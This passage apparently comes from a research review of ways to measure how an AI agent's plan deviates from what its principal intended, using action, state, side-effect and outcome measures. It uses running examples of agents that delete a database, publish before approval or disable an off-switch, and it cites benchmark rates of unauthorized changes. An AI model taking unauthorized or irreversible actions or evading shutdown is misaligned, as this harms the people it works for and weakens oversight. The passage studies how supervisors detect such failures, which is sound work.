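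This method captures only the flow of data. If an approval tool returns "OK", the publishing tool doesn't use that output as input, so the method finds no dependency between them, however important approval is to the company. Text matching can also produce false dependencies, such as when two calls contain the same order number because the customer supplied it.

Sun and Kazakov's main finding was that a simple classifier could predict these dependencies from the internal activations of the language model Qwen3-32B. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.869, compared with 0.792 for a classifier that used only the positions of the calls. A supervisor might one day use such a classifier to find dependencies that the text doesn't show, but this one was trained on labels produced by text matching.

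*De-Linearizing Agent Traces* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) infers which actions depend on one another by comparing many successful runs of the same task. If action A comes before B in some runs and after it in others, neither can depend on the other. If A always comes first, B may depend on it. The paper tests a statistical version of this idea on six cloud-computing tasks for which experts had written down the true dependencies. It reports F1, which combines the share of inferred dependencies that are correct with the share of true ones found. F1 reached 0.95 when the runs showed every independent pair of actions in both orders, but was about 0.41 or lower when they showed 80% or fewer of those pairs in both orders.

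This method could pick up a safeguard that nobody wrote down. If every recorded run gets approval before publishing, it will probably infer that publishing depends on approval. But it will also turn mere habits into rules. For a scientific workflow with 48 true dependencies, it found 44 and added 20 that didn't exist. Li and colleagues regard the extra ones as safe because they only make execution slower, but each could cause a false alarm for a supervisor.

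Language models can also judge which steps depend on one another. *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026) instructs a model to add a link only if the later step would have been impossible or clearly wrong without the earlier one. *DeFA* (2026) combines links that a language model infers with rules about message formats, such as the rule that a tool's result depends on the request for it. It uses the resulting graph to trace failures.

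There is some evidence that dependency graphs help trace failures. In *AgentEval* (2026), human reviewers labelled 195 steps as failures across 450 test cases. An automated judge found 67% of them when it scored each step separately and 89% when it also had the dependency graph. Errors in earlier steps caused 63% of the failures.

Zhao's results are a reason to be cautious about graphs recovered from trajectories. Zhao extracted dependencies from six collections of agent runs, mostly by linking steps that used the same file, database or web resource, and used summaries of the graphs to predict which runs would fail. On three of the collections, these predictions were better than those based only on the length and size of the run. Zhao then rewired the graphs so that each step depended on the same number of earlier steps as before, but on different ones. The rewired graphs predicted failure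 about as well as the real ones, with an average difference of 0.0003 on the same 0.5-to-1 scale.

The test was limited because two of the four summaries can't change when the graph is rewired this way. But a causal-link distance depends entirely on which steps are linked, and Zhao notes that no collection of agent runs has large-scale labels showing what each step actually relied on. Without such labels, nobody can say how accurate a distance based on recovered links would be.

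### Scoring an agent's plan as a graph

Some agents write out a plan and its dependencies before they act, so the dependencies don't have to be recovered afterward. *OrchDAG* (Lu, Liu and Dong, 2025) represents such a plan as a graph whose nodes are tool calls and whose edges show where one call's output becomes another's input. It compares this graph with the correct one by graph edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one into the other. Each change adds or removes a node or an edge, or relabels a node. The distance is then divided by the number of changes needed to build both graphs from nothing, which gives a score from 0 to 1. The training reward is one minus this score, so a model gets partial credit for a partly correct plan.

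Graph edit distance penalises the use of equivalent tools much less than causal-link distance does. With the dummy actions included, the intended plan has six nodes and six links, so building it from an empty graph takes 12 changes. Building SUBSTITUTED also takes 12, and relabelling two nodes turns one plan into the other. If all changes count equally, dividing those two changes by the 24 needed to build both plans gives a distance of 0.08, compared with a causal-link distance of 0.80. The distance is smaller because relabelling an action leaves its links in place, whereas the Jaccard formula counts each of those links as lost and replaced. REORDERED still has a distance of 0, and DELETING, which has one extra node and no extra links, has a distance of 1/25, or 0.04.

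Another choice is whether to compare only direct dependencies. Suppose the agent adds a spelling check between drafting and publishing, so that a path through the new step replaces the direct link. *RobustFlow* (2025) compares which steps lead to which others, directly or indirectly, so drafting still leads to publishing. *Raven* (2026) compares graphs after removing every link that a longer path already implies, but this would still count the spelling check as a change.

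All of these scores require a reference graph. Lu and colleagues have one because they generated their tasks from graphs, but a principal who wrote a single sentence does not. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that displays the agent's proposed plan as a graph and lets the user add, remove, merge or split steps before and during execution. A graph the user has corrected represents their intention better than one they have never seen, but only in the parts they thought to check.

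Even with an approved reference, the scores are hard to interpret. *WorkflowPerturb* (Kanda, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) was motivated by a problem at Microsoft, where a system turns troubleshooting guides into workflows that an engineer reviews. Whenever the system changes, someone has to decide whether its new workflows are still equivalent to the approved ones. Kanda and colleagues removed, merged or reworded 10%, 30% or 50% of the steps in 4,973 mostly short reference workflows, then recommended scores and alert thresholds for each kind of change.

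For missing steps, Kanda and colleagues recommended mainly structural scores, such as the size of the largest piece of graph that two workflows share. At the recommended threshold, the check missed 41.6% of the workflows that had lost 30% of their steps. Harmless rewording caused false alarms in up to 21.5% of cases, because the program matches steps by the similarity of their descriptions and sometimes fails to match a reworded one. A stricter threshold would catch more missing steps but raise more false alarms. They did not test added steps, changes of order or wrong dependencies, so it is unknown how well such a check would catch an agent that deletes the database or publishes before approval.

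## Comparing plans by the states they pass through

A company that commissions a report cares whether the report was sent, whether someone approved it first and whether the database still exists afterwards. It rarely cares which tool fetched the figures. The states that a plan passes through record what the company cares about directly, so a comparison of states treats two plans as the same if they do the same things to the world, whatever their actions are called.

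Comparing states also works for plans written in different forms. *Domain Independent Approaches for Finding Diverse Plans* (Srivastava, Nguyen and colleagues, 2007) mentions four: a fixed list of actions, a plan with branches for different contingencies, a hierarchical plan, and a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for each state. These have no common format, but carrying out any of them produces a sequence of states. However, someone has to run or simulate the plans. If actions have random outcomes, the tester also has to compare many runs, or how often each state occurs.

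### The state-sequence distance

The state-sequence distance is the average difference between the states that two plans reach after the same number of actions. Nguyen and colleagues measure the difference between two states, Δ, as the Jaccard distance between the sets of facts true in each. When one plan is longer, its extra states have no counterpart, and there are two conventions for handling them.

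Suppose the longer plan passes through the states *s*₁ to *s*ₙ after its actions, and the shorter one through *t*₁ to *t*ₘ. The full-penalty convention counts every unmatched state as wholly different:

*d* = [Δ(*s*₁, *t*₁) + … + Δ(*s*ₘ, *t*ₘ) + (*n* − *m*)] / *n*.

The held-state convention assumes that the world stays as the shorter plan left it, and compares the unmatched states with that plan's last state:

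*d* = [Δ(*s*₁, *t*₁) + … + Δ(*s*ₘ, *t*ₘ) + Δ(*s*ₘ₊₁, *t*ₘ) + … + Δ(*s*ₙ, *t*ₘ)] / *n*.

In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, two plans with no actions in common are 13/18, or 0.72, apart with the full penalty and 0.5 apart with the held state. Their experiments used the full penalty.

In the running example, REORDERED differs from the intended plan only in the state after the third action, when the report is published but not yet approved. That state and the intended one share three of their five distinct facts, so they differ by 0.4, and the average over four steps is 0.10. SUBSTITUTED passes through the same states as the intended plan, so its distance is 0. DELETING matches the intended plan for four steps, then adds a fifth state in which the database is gone. If the extra state receives the full penalty of 1, the distance is 1/5, or 0.20. If it is instead compared with the last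 intended state, the two differ by one fact in five, so the distance is 0.2/5, or 0.04.

Of the three distances that Nguyen and colleagues define, only this one detects the late approval, and only this one treats equivalent tools as equivalent. But REORDERED would still get 0.10 if its last two steps had made charts and tables. Swapping the first two steps of such a plan would give a higher distance, 0.17, because fewer facts are true at that point, so each difference is a larger share of the total.

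A principal who cares about a particular order can name the states to avoid. Nguyen and colleagues mention PDDL3, a planning language in which users can state preferences about the whole sequence of states, such as that the report is never published while unapproved. Unlike an extra precondition on "publish", such a preference leaves the action table unchanged. But it gives a yes or no instead of a distance, and the principal still has to think of the rule in advance.

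### Extra steps and alignment

Under the full penalty, DELETING would score 0.20 whatever its fifth step did, even if that step only wrote a line to a log file. If the held state were used instead, writing the log line would score 0.03, only slightly less than the deletion.

An extra step near the start distorts the comparison more, because it shifts every later state. The plan that fetches the figures twice (extract, export, draft, approve, publish) is one step behind the intended plan at steps two through four. The differences at those steps are 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, so the distance is 0.36 with the full penalty and 0.16 with the held state. Under either convention, the redundant download counts as a larger departure than deleting the database.

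Aligning the two sequences before comparing them solves this problem. Dynamic time warping, for example, matches each state with one or more states in the other sequence, keeping both in order and making the total difference as small as possible. Fetching the figures twice only repeats a state, so both copies match the same intended state and the distance is 0.

| Plan | Full penalty | Held state | Aligned |
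| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| REORDERED | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| SUBSTITUTED | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DELETING | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Figures fetched twice | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0 |

However, alignment hides delays. If the intended plan takes a website offline for one step and the agent leaves it offline for fifty, alignment matches all fifty states to the same intended state, and the distance is still 0.

A lasting change that the intended plan doesn't include has the opposite problem, because it counts again at every step. Suppose the agent deletes the database straight after exporting the figures instead of at the end. The actions and the final state are the same as in DELETING, but the aligned distance rises from 0.04 to 0.26. Counting every step makes sense for a temporary outage, but not for a permanent loss. Comparing only the final states would remove this repeated counting, but it would also miss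 the late approval.

The result also depends on how often someone records the state. Srivastava and colleagues describe two plans with the same three actions, but one carries them out at the same time. That plan has no intermediate states, so the plans count as different. Similarly, an agent might run all four intended steps from one script, leaving a single state to record at the end. The run's distance from the intended plan would be 0.90 with the full penalty and 0.30 with the held state, and the record wouldn't show whether approval came before publication.

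### Choosing and weighting the facts

These numbers are all based on states of at most five facts. A real company's systems contain millions, and whoever describes the state has to decide which to include.

Suppose the description also includes 95 facts that stay true throughout, such as the existence of other files. Deleting the database now changes one fact in a hundred, so DELETING's held-state distance falls from 0.04 to 0.002. REORDERED's distance falls from 0.10 to 0.005. With the full penalty, DELETING's distance stays at 0.20, but only because the penalty for an unmatched state doesn't depend on what that state contains.

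The model's level of detail affects the distances just as much. If the modeller records each of the database's 10,000 rows as a separate fact, DELETING's held-state distance rises to 0.20 and REORDERED's falls almost to 0. If the modeller leaves the database out, DELETING's held-state distance is 0. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, point out that people usually build planning models by hand for specific tasks, and that these models often lack the symbols needed to represent side effects.

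Klassen and colleagues suggest giving some facts more weight than others, such as whether a vase is broken. In the running example, giving the database a weight of 10 and every other fact a weight of 1 raises DELETING's held-state distance from 0.04 to 0.14. But it also lowers REORDERED's from 0.10 to 0.04, because the Jaccard formula divides by the total weight, and this makes the late approval harder to detect. Adding up the weights of the changed facts without dividing would avoid this.

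### Using a baseline instead of a plan

Research on side effects, or changes to the world that the goal did not require, uses a baseline state instead of a reference plan. The baseline is the state the world was in before some or all of the agent's actions, or would have been in without them.

Much of this work comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) subtract a penalty from the reward at each step, equal to the deviation from the baseline times a weight, β. Ideally, β is high enough that the agent walks around a vase instead of breaking it to save a second, but low enough that it still breaks eggs when the task is to make an omelette.

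The choice of baseline carries an assumption about what the principal wants.

| Baseline | The world as it | Assumed wish of the principal | Typical failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting state | was before the agent began | Things stay as they were | The agent prevents changes that others want |
| Inaction | would be if the agent had never acted | Things go as they would have without the agent | The agent undoes its own useful work |
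| Stepwise inaction | would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Each action changes little compared with pausing | Pausing may itself be disastrous |

Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated the first two failures in small grid worlds. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, and the agent only has to walk to a goal square. Eating the sushi changes the world irreversibly, so with the starting-state baseline the agent took the dish off the belt before the person could eat it. In the other, the agent earns a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so the inaction baseline counts an intact vase as a deviation. The agent collected its reward, then put the vase back on the belt to break.

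Stepwise inaction avoided both failures. To detect delayed effects, the program also has to simulate what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the remaining weakness with a car on a winding road. Doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

### Relative reachability

The deviation in these experiments was relative reachability, which measures how many possible states the agent has made harder or impossible to reach. Let *R*(*x*; *y*) be the reachability of state *y* from state *x*. In a world without chance, this is a discount factor between 0 and 1 raised to the number of steps on the shortest route. With a factor of 1, it is simply 1 if the agent can get there at all and 0 if it can't. For the current state *s*, the baseline state *b* and the set *S* of all states, the deviation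 is

*d*(*s*; *b*) = (1/|*S*|) Σ max(*R*(*b*; *y*) − *R*(*s*; *y*), 0),

where the sum runs over all states *y* in *S*. States that have become easier to reach don't offset the losses.

This measure needs no list of important facts, but it depends heavily on which actions the model contains. In the running example, the agent can reach 12 states from the start. With a discount factor of 1 and the stepwise baseline, exporting the figures puts 2 of those states out of reach, drafting the report rules out another 2, approving it 4, and publishing it 2. All this ordinary work counts as irreversible because the action table has no way to remove figures or withdraw a report. Deleting the database at the end gets the smallest penalty of the five actions because no remaining action in the model needs the database, so the deletion rules out only 1 state.

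The result reverses if the model includes an undo action for each of the four ordinary steps. The agent can then reach 32 states. The ordinary steps rule out none of them, while the deletion rules out 16, so its penalty is 0.5. A supervisor relying on a model without undo actions would worry about the wrong step.

### Attainable utility preservation

Relative reachability treats all states as equally worth reaching. Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) proposed in *Conservative Agency*, instead measures how an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals. Each of these goals is an auxiliary reward function. For reward function *i*, let *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) be the most reward the agent could collect in future, with later rewards discounted, if it took action *a* in state *s*. The penalty compares this with doing nothing, written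 ∅:

penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|.

The agent's reward is its task reward minus λ times the scaled penalty, which is this penalty divided by a term such as the sum of the *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅).

The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues penalize gains because an agent facing shutdown could otherwise disable its off-switch without penalty, since staying on only increases what it can achieve. However, Krakovna and colleagues note that such a penalty also discourages desirable changes.

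Turner and colleagues tested the method in five grid worlds. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on its belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to someone. The full method passed all five tests. A version that penalized only losses failed the off-switch test, and relative reachability with the inaction baseline failed both that test and the vase test. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass with the stepwise baseline and a penalty on gains, so the method's advantage probably came from those two choices.

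The auxiliary rewards were random, and as few as five were enough. The method assumes that a principal's real but unknown wishes depend on many of the same conditions as arbitrary other goals, so keeping those goals achievable also protects the real wishes. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, later found that preserving a single random reward helped agents avoid many side effects in more complex environments. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) brings the assumption closer to what a principal might want by rewarding the agent for staying able to do tasks it might be given later.

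### What other people can still do

An agent can preserve all its own abilities and still get in someone's way. Klassen and colleagues give the example of a tall robot that puts an object on a high shelf, where the robot can still reach it but shorter agents can't. They define three kinds of side effect in classical planning.

A fluent is a fact that can change, and a fluent side effect is a change in a fluent that the goal didn't mention. The intended plan in the running example has two, the figures and the report, and so do REORDERED and SUBSTITUTED. DELETING has three. A planner that minimized the number of these side effects would keep the database. But if it also had an action for erasing files, it would erase the figures and the report once the report was published.

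A plan has a goal side effect if another agent could have achieved some goal before the plan but can't afterwards. It has a policy side effect if the other agent's existing way of achieving a goal no longer works, even if another way does. Whoever sets up the problem lists the goals or policies to protect, with a weight for each, and a plan's score is the total weight of those it blocks. If the list includes an auditor's need to consult the database, DELETING scores 1 and the other plans score 0.

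To find the plan with the lowest score, Klassen and colleagues convert the problem into ordinary planning with costs, much as Saetti and Scala did for plan repair. In their main example, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaves oil on every square it touches. A beaver and a raccoon can't cross the oil, and between them they have three possible goals. The truck can clean up to three squares. Ordinary planning produced 17 fluent side effects and blocked all three goals. Minimizing fluent side effects reduced them to 13 but still blocked all three goals, while minimizing goal side effects blocked only one. Changing fewer facts therefore doesn't reliably protect what others need, and it can even do harm. On one of the other 11 test problems, minimizing fluent side effects reduced them from 6 to 2 but blocked a goal that ordinary planning had left achievable.

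Protecting goals took more computing, with planning time for the truck rising from 0.5 seconds to 38 seconds. The method also assumes that the others act only after the agent has finished, and that the list covers what matters to them.

### Baselines for agents that use software

These measures have been hard to apply to today's agents. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues that they work only in fairly simple environments, such as grid worlds, because they require observable states, whereas advanced agents operate in settings that nobody can observe fully.

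*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) extends attainable utility preservation to an agent that can't see the whole state. The penalty compares the auxiliary values the agent expects, given its beliefs, before and after an action. It is one of four safety terms that take priority over the task reward, and Nayebi proves limits on how often an agent with this design would violate them. But a penalty based on the agent's beliefs can't reflect damage the agent fails to predict. An agent that didn't know the database was the only copy might expect little harm from deleting it.

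*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the auxiliary rewards with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller models. It compares each action's scores with those of a cautious default, such as deferring to a person.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) uses permission as the baseline. For each of 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, the benchmark specifies which changes the user has authorized. A program extracts every successful change from the agent's trajectory and flags any that the user has not authorized. This method does not require predicting what would have happened without the agent, and it assumes that the principal wants nothing changed without permission.

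Across 11 language models, 15.2% of runs included an unauthorized change, as did 12.8% of the runs that reached the goal. The second figure includes runs on 45 tasks with ambiguous instructions, where the agent should ask before doing anything and there is no goal state that a run could fail to reach. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of the runs that reached the goal included an unauthorized change. A check of the goal alone would pass these runs, as it passes DELETING.

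The benchmark counts violations but doesn't measure how serious they are. Its program also compares *sets* of changes, so it ignores the order in which they happen. If the company authorizes the four intended actions, the program will flag the deletion, but it will accept a report sent before anyone approved it.

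## Comparing plans by their subgoals and outcomes

A principal who delegates a task usually leaves the method open, so holding the agent to a list of actions, or even to a sequence of states, enforces choices the principal never made. On this view, a plan strays only if its outcome differs from what the principal wanted, or if its method differs in a way that matters to them.

A difference in subgoals or outcomes is probably close to what most people mean when they complain that an agent didn't do what they asked. The difficulty is deciding which ways of achieving the goal matter. Planning researchers have compared plans by their final states, by the subgoals they reach, and by features chosen by a domain expert.

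### The final state

The outcome distance between two plans is the difference between their final states. One form is the Jaccard distance between the sets of all facts that are true at the end of each plan, and the other counts only the facts that appear in the goal.

REORDERED and SUBSTITUTED end in the same state as the intended plan, so their outcome distance is 0 in both forms. DELETING ends with four of the five intended facts, so its distance is 0.20 over all facts. Its distance over the goal facts is 0 because the report is approved and published.

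If the goal is a plain list of facts, every plan that reaches it scores 0 over those facts, so this form can only be used to distinguish successes from failures. An agent that published the report but never got it approved would score 0.5.

The main objection to judging plans by their results is that goals don't include what everyone takes for granted, such as the database still existing afterwards. Counting all facts avoids having to list these assumptions, but it also counts changes that nobody minds. If the agent follows the intended plan but leaves a temporary file behind, its distance over all facts is 1/6 (0.17), almost as large as the distance for deleting the database.

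A defender of outcome measures can reply that the principal can add to the list of facts that count. The last column shows the results of adding the database to the two goal facts.

| Plan | All facts | Goal facts | Goal facts and database |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| REORDERED | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SUBSTITUTED | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DELETING | 0.20 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Intended, plus a temporary file | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |

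This reply has merit because the additions can be reused. A company could specify once that every task must preserve customer records, backups and access settings, whereas a reference plan serves only one task. But the list covers only what somebody thought to include, which is why side-effect measures penalize unrequested changes in general.

REORDERED gets 0 in every column because the model's final state doesn't show whether approval or publication came first. The final state of a real system may show the order, because publishing software usually stores the time of each approval and publication. The comparison would have to use the order of the two timestamps, because the times themselves differ between any two runs.

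There is little experimental evidence on final-state comparisons. Sohrabi, Riabov and colleagues, in *Finding Diverse High-Quality Plans for Hypothesis Generation*, used them to group possible explanations of suspicious activity on a computer network, each written as a plan. Their planner found the lowest-cost plans, many of them near-duplicates, then grouped similar ones and kept one from each group. Grouping by final state or by cost was among the fastest methods, but the plans it kept scored worst on variety. The test measured variety by how much the plans' actions differed, so the result mostly shows that plans with different final states can share many actions, as DELETING and the intended plan do.

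### Landmarks

A landmark is a fact, or a choice among several facts, that must be true at some point in every successful plan, possibly at the start.

A program can find landmarks by working backwards from the goal. In the running example, only the approve action makes *approved* true, and it needs the report, so *report* is a landmark. Either draft or compose can produce the report, but both need the figures, so *figures* is a landmark too. Both ways of getting the figures need the database. All five facts are therefore landmarks. By definition, every valid plan reaches all of them, so single-fact landmarks can't distinguish one valid plan from another.

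Plans can differ in how they satisfy a "disjunctive landmark", which *Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (2011) describes as a set of facts of which every solution must make at least one true. Suppose that export runs under the company's service account and extract needs an employee's password. Every plan then has to open the account or enter the password, so this choice is a disjunctive landmark. The intended plan opens the account, while SUBSTITUTED enters the password, which the company might well object to.

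Bryce (2014), in *Landmark-Based Plan Distance Measures for Diverse Planning*, proposed a distance that compares how plans satisfy disjunctive landmarks. Each landmark is a set of alternatives, and every valid plan must make at least one of them true, but plans can differ in which ones. A simple score of this kind would be the share of landmarks that two plans satisfy through different alternatives.

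Computing such a distance requires a list of landmarks, and finding all of them is infeasible for large problems. *The LAMA Planner* (2014) notes that deciding whether a given fact is a landmark is PSPACE-hard, which in the worst case makes it as hard as planning itself. LAMA uses only the landmarks it can find quickly, each of which is either a single fact or a choice among facts. It estimates the remaining distance to the goal by counting the landmarks it has yet to reach.

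Bryce built a planner on top of LAMA that searches for plans with different landmarks. In the experiments, plans that were far apart by landmarks were also far apart by actions, and landmark distance was less likely than the older distances to increase because of irrelevant or redundant actions. The second result makes sense because driving a truck back and forth adds an unshared action with every trip, but no new facts become true after the first few trips.

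For a supervisor, the same property is a weakness. DELETING satisfies the same landmarks as the intended plan, so its landmark distance is 0. The database's existence is a landmark, but it only has to hold at some point, and the database existed at the start. Disjunctive landmarks also include trivial choices. If a firm has two trucks, "the crate is in truck 0 or truck 1" counts as a landmark just as the choice between the service account and the password does, and the planning model doesn't mark either as more important.

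Landmarks may be more useful as signs of progress. *Monitoring Plan Optimality using Landmarks and Domain Independent Heuristics*, by Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, combines them with estimates of the remaining distance to the goal to detect when an observed agent's actions don't contribute to a known goal. This method needs a planning model but no reference plan. It could flag the deletion for bringing the goal no closer, but it could also flag a line written to a log file for the same reason. Pereira and colleagues give two innocent explanations for such deviations: the agent may not be a perfect optimizer, or it may be working on several unrelated tasks at once.

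### The order of subgoals

In the paper that introduced the flexibility measure, Abdelwahed and colleagues also proposed comparing when each plan achieves each part of the goal. Treating the goal facts as subgoals avoids the expensive search for landmarks. The method works as follows:

1. Assign a letter to each goal fact.
2. Simulate the plan one action at a time.
3. After each action, write down the letter of the goal fact it achieved, or X if it achieved none.
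4. Compare the two plans' strings position by position. The distance is the number of positions that differ, divided by the length of the longer string.

If A stands for *approved* and P for *published*, the intended plan becomes XXAP and REORDERED becomes XXPA. Two of the four positions differ, so the distance is 0.50. SUBSTITUTED has the same string as the intended plan, so its distance is 0. The measure detects the late approval only because approval is part of the goal, and approval would have no letter if the company had asked only for a published report.

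The Xs make the measure sensitive to timing. Fetching the figures twice gives XXXAP, which differs in three of the five positions if a missing position counts as a difference. That distance, 0.60, is higher than the one for publishing before approval. DELETING gets 0.20 for its extra position, as would a plan with a harmless fifth action. Dropping the Xs and comparing only the order of the remaining letters would reduce the distances for fetching twice and for DELETING to 0.

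Abdelwahed and colleagues illustrated the measure with pairs of plans from standard planning problems. The distance was 0 between the two plans that moved the same crates with different trucks. Another pair had the same 15 actions and an action distance of 0, but one plan set down a certain crate in its tenth step and the other in its last. Their subgoal strings differed in five of 15 positions, for a distance of 0.33, and Abdelwahed and colleagues considered these plans clearly different.

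However, the measure also gave 0.33 for two plans to fly a passenger to another city that differed only in when the plane refuelled, which Abdelwahed and colleagues regarded as almost identical. No maximum distance can therefore accept one of these pairs and reject the other. They suggest adding landmarks to the list of subgoals, which might help, but a longer list would also produce more unimportant differences in order.

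### Features chosen by someone who knows the domain

All the measures so far take their categories from the planning model. The alternative is to ask someone who knows the domain what makes two plans different.

Myers and Lee (1999), in *Generating Qualitatively Different Plans through Metatheoretic Biases*, compare travel plans by their cost, their duration and the kilometres covered. They scale each criterion to run from 0 to 1, so that each plan becomes a point in space, and take the straight-line distance between the points. If *e*ᵢ(*P*) is plan *P*'s value on criterion *i*, then

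*d*(*P*, *Q*) = √( Σ (*e*ᵢ(*P*) − *e*ᵢ(*Q*))² ).

Two trips that differ by 0.3 in cost, 0.4 in duration and 0 in kilometres are 0.5 apart, regardless of airline. With three criteria, the largest possible distance is √3, or about 1.73. Like the Jaccard distance, this distance is symmetric, so a saving counts as much as an equal overspend.

To produce varied plans, the planner needs information about which choices make a trip cheap or fast. Myers and Lee supply this in a metatheory, a layer of description on top of the planning model. It labels actions with features such as air, land or water travel, and ranks the features by affordability, comfort and time efficiency. Private transport, for instance, ranks above public transport for comfort but below it for affordability. To get five plans, the program divides each ranking into five bands and randomly assigns each plan one band from every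 ranking. The planner then gives priority to choices within the plan's bands.

Myers and Lee tested three combinations of rankings against a planner that chose at random. Each method generated 100 sets of plans for each set size from two to nine. For sets of up to six plans, the guided planner's plans were further apart, and the results varied less from one set to the next. The advantage faded for larger sets. Myers and Lee acknowledge that some of the advantage was to be expected, because the affordability ranking that guided the planner correlates strongly with the cost criterion in the distance.

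A metatheory takes a lot of work to write. Coman and Muñoz-Avila (2011), in *Generating Diverse Plans Using Quantitative and Qualitative Plan Distance Metrics*, argue that the little domain knowledge needed to compare plans can be built into the distance metric instead. They call a distance quantitative if it counts the parts of a plan without interpreting them, and qualitative if it relies on knowledge of the domain. In a model of ancient warfare, for example, someone who knows the domain might treat attacking with a battering ram and attacking with a catapult as the same strategy, and building fortifications as a different one.

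#### The Wargus test

Coman and Muñoz-Avila tested this in Wargus, a strategy game in which the player's army fights one controlled by the computer. Their qualitative distance between two plans was 0 if both attacked with the same type of unit, such as archers, and 1 if they attacked with different types. Their quantitative distance was Fox and colleagues' count of the actions that appear in only one of the two plans.

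The planner produced its first plan in the usual way. For each later plan, it weighed a partial plan's closeness to the goal against its average distance from the plans already found. A third method, used as a baseline, ignored distance and picked its next step at random 30% of the time.

The researchers used five scenarios on a small map. For each scenario, every method produced three sets of four plans, and each plan was run in the game four times. The researchers averaged each plan's results on the game's own score, which reflects the damage an army inflicts and suffers, and counted the different scores in each set. The counts for the three sets add up to at most 12 per scenario.

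| Scenario | Chosen by unit type | Chosen by counted actions | Random steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 12 | 9 | 4 |
| 4 | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Total out of 60 | 48 | 34 | 17 |

The plans chosen by unit type varied more in play than those chosen by action count in every scenario. They were also shorter on average, because using the action count led the planner to add unnecessary steps. *Solution Diversity in Planning* (Coman, 2012) reports the same advantage in this test and a related one, in which the planner adapted old plans and the researchers also looked at how long battles lasted.

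This is good evidence that plans with different actions often lead to the same result, but weaker evidence that experts choose better features in general. Coman and Muñoz-Avila picked unit type partly because losing different units carries different score penalties, so the feature was directly connected to the score they used to judge it. The experiment also didn't test whether plans close together lead to similar results, which a maximum distance relies on. In Wargus, two plans that both attack with archers have a distance of 0 even if they send the archers to different places.

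### Declaring which differences matter

Behaviour planning lets the user declare which differences between plans count, instead of reducing them to a single number. *Behaviour Planning* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues, 2024) introduced a version in which the user chooses some features and the values each can take, which together form a grid. Each cell of the grid is a "behaviour", and plans in the same cell count as equivalent. In the paper's example of planetary rovers, one feature is the order in which the rovers collect soil, rock and images, and the other is how many rovers the plan uses.

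They argue against using a single number because nobody can tell from it why two plans differ. A distance of 0.4 doesn't show whether the difference is in the plans' order, the rovers they use or something irrelevant, while a pair of cells does. The number can also mislead. They compare two sets of three rover plans. Set A scores as more varied by actions (0.81 against 0.55) and by states (0.47 against 0.29), but its plans fall into only two cells, while those of set B fall into three.

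To generate varied plans, the planner finds one, forbids its cell and searches again. Abdelwahed and colleagues tested this on 1,450 tasks from 41 domains. When they asked for five plans of the shortest possible length, the new planner solved 213 tasks, while an existing planner that forbids plans instead of cells solved 587. On the 183 tasks that both solved, the new planner's plans covered 812 cells and the existing planner's covered 614. The new planner was built to cover more cells, so the number of tasks it couldn't solve is more informative than its cell count. Its slowness matters less for supervision, because the agent has already produced a plan and the supervisor only has to work out which cell it belongs to.

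For the running example, the company could declare two features.

| Plan | Database survives | Approval before publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intended | yes | yes |
| REORDERED | yes | no |
| SUBSTITUTED | yes | yes |
| DELETING | no | yes |

SUBSTITUTED is in the same cell as the intended plan, and the table shows why the other two are not. Writing an extra line to a log file increases the state-sequence distance but doesn't affect this comparison.

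But these features work so well because they were chosen after the failures were known. An agent that followed the intended plan and also sent the figures to a competitor would stay in the intended cell. A company could improve its grid by adding a feature after each incident, but each kind of incident would have to happen once before the grid could detect it.

The grid also shows only whether two plans differ, not by how much. In *From Stories to Cities to Games*, Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues (2026) generated land-use plans for the Scottish town of St Andrews and sorted them by their scores for sustainability and diversity of use. Their lowest band runs from 0% to 20% and the next from 20% to 30%, so scores of 19% and 21% count as different, but 1% and 19% count as the same.

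Another of their case studies shows how much a loosely worded goal can permit. They asked for stories about Aladdin in which some character marries another, and used the final marriages as the feature. Many different marriages satisfy this goal, so valid plans can differ even in their goal facts. In one story Aladdin uses a love spell to marry Jasmine, and in others the genie decides who marries the dragon. Only the author can say which of these endings are acceptable.

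The land-use plans relied on a newer version of the method, described in *Diverse Planning with Simulators via Linear Temporal Logic* (2025). This version needs a simulator but no table of preconditions and effects. That suits software agents better, since a company can often let an agent work on a test copy of its systems. The user writes the features in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about what is always or eventually true, so "the database always exists" is easy to express.

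The third case study used this version to find different ways through part of a Super Mario game. The only feature was whether Mario killed any enemies or avoided them all. The researchers considered adding others, such as the number of coins collected, but had trouble extracting that information from the game. They also acknowledge that designing the features takes work. A company faces the same limits with its own software. It can require approval before publication, but it can check this only if its systems record when each one happened.

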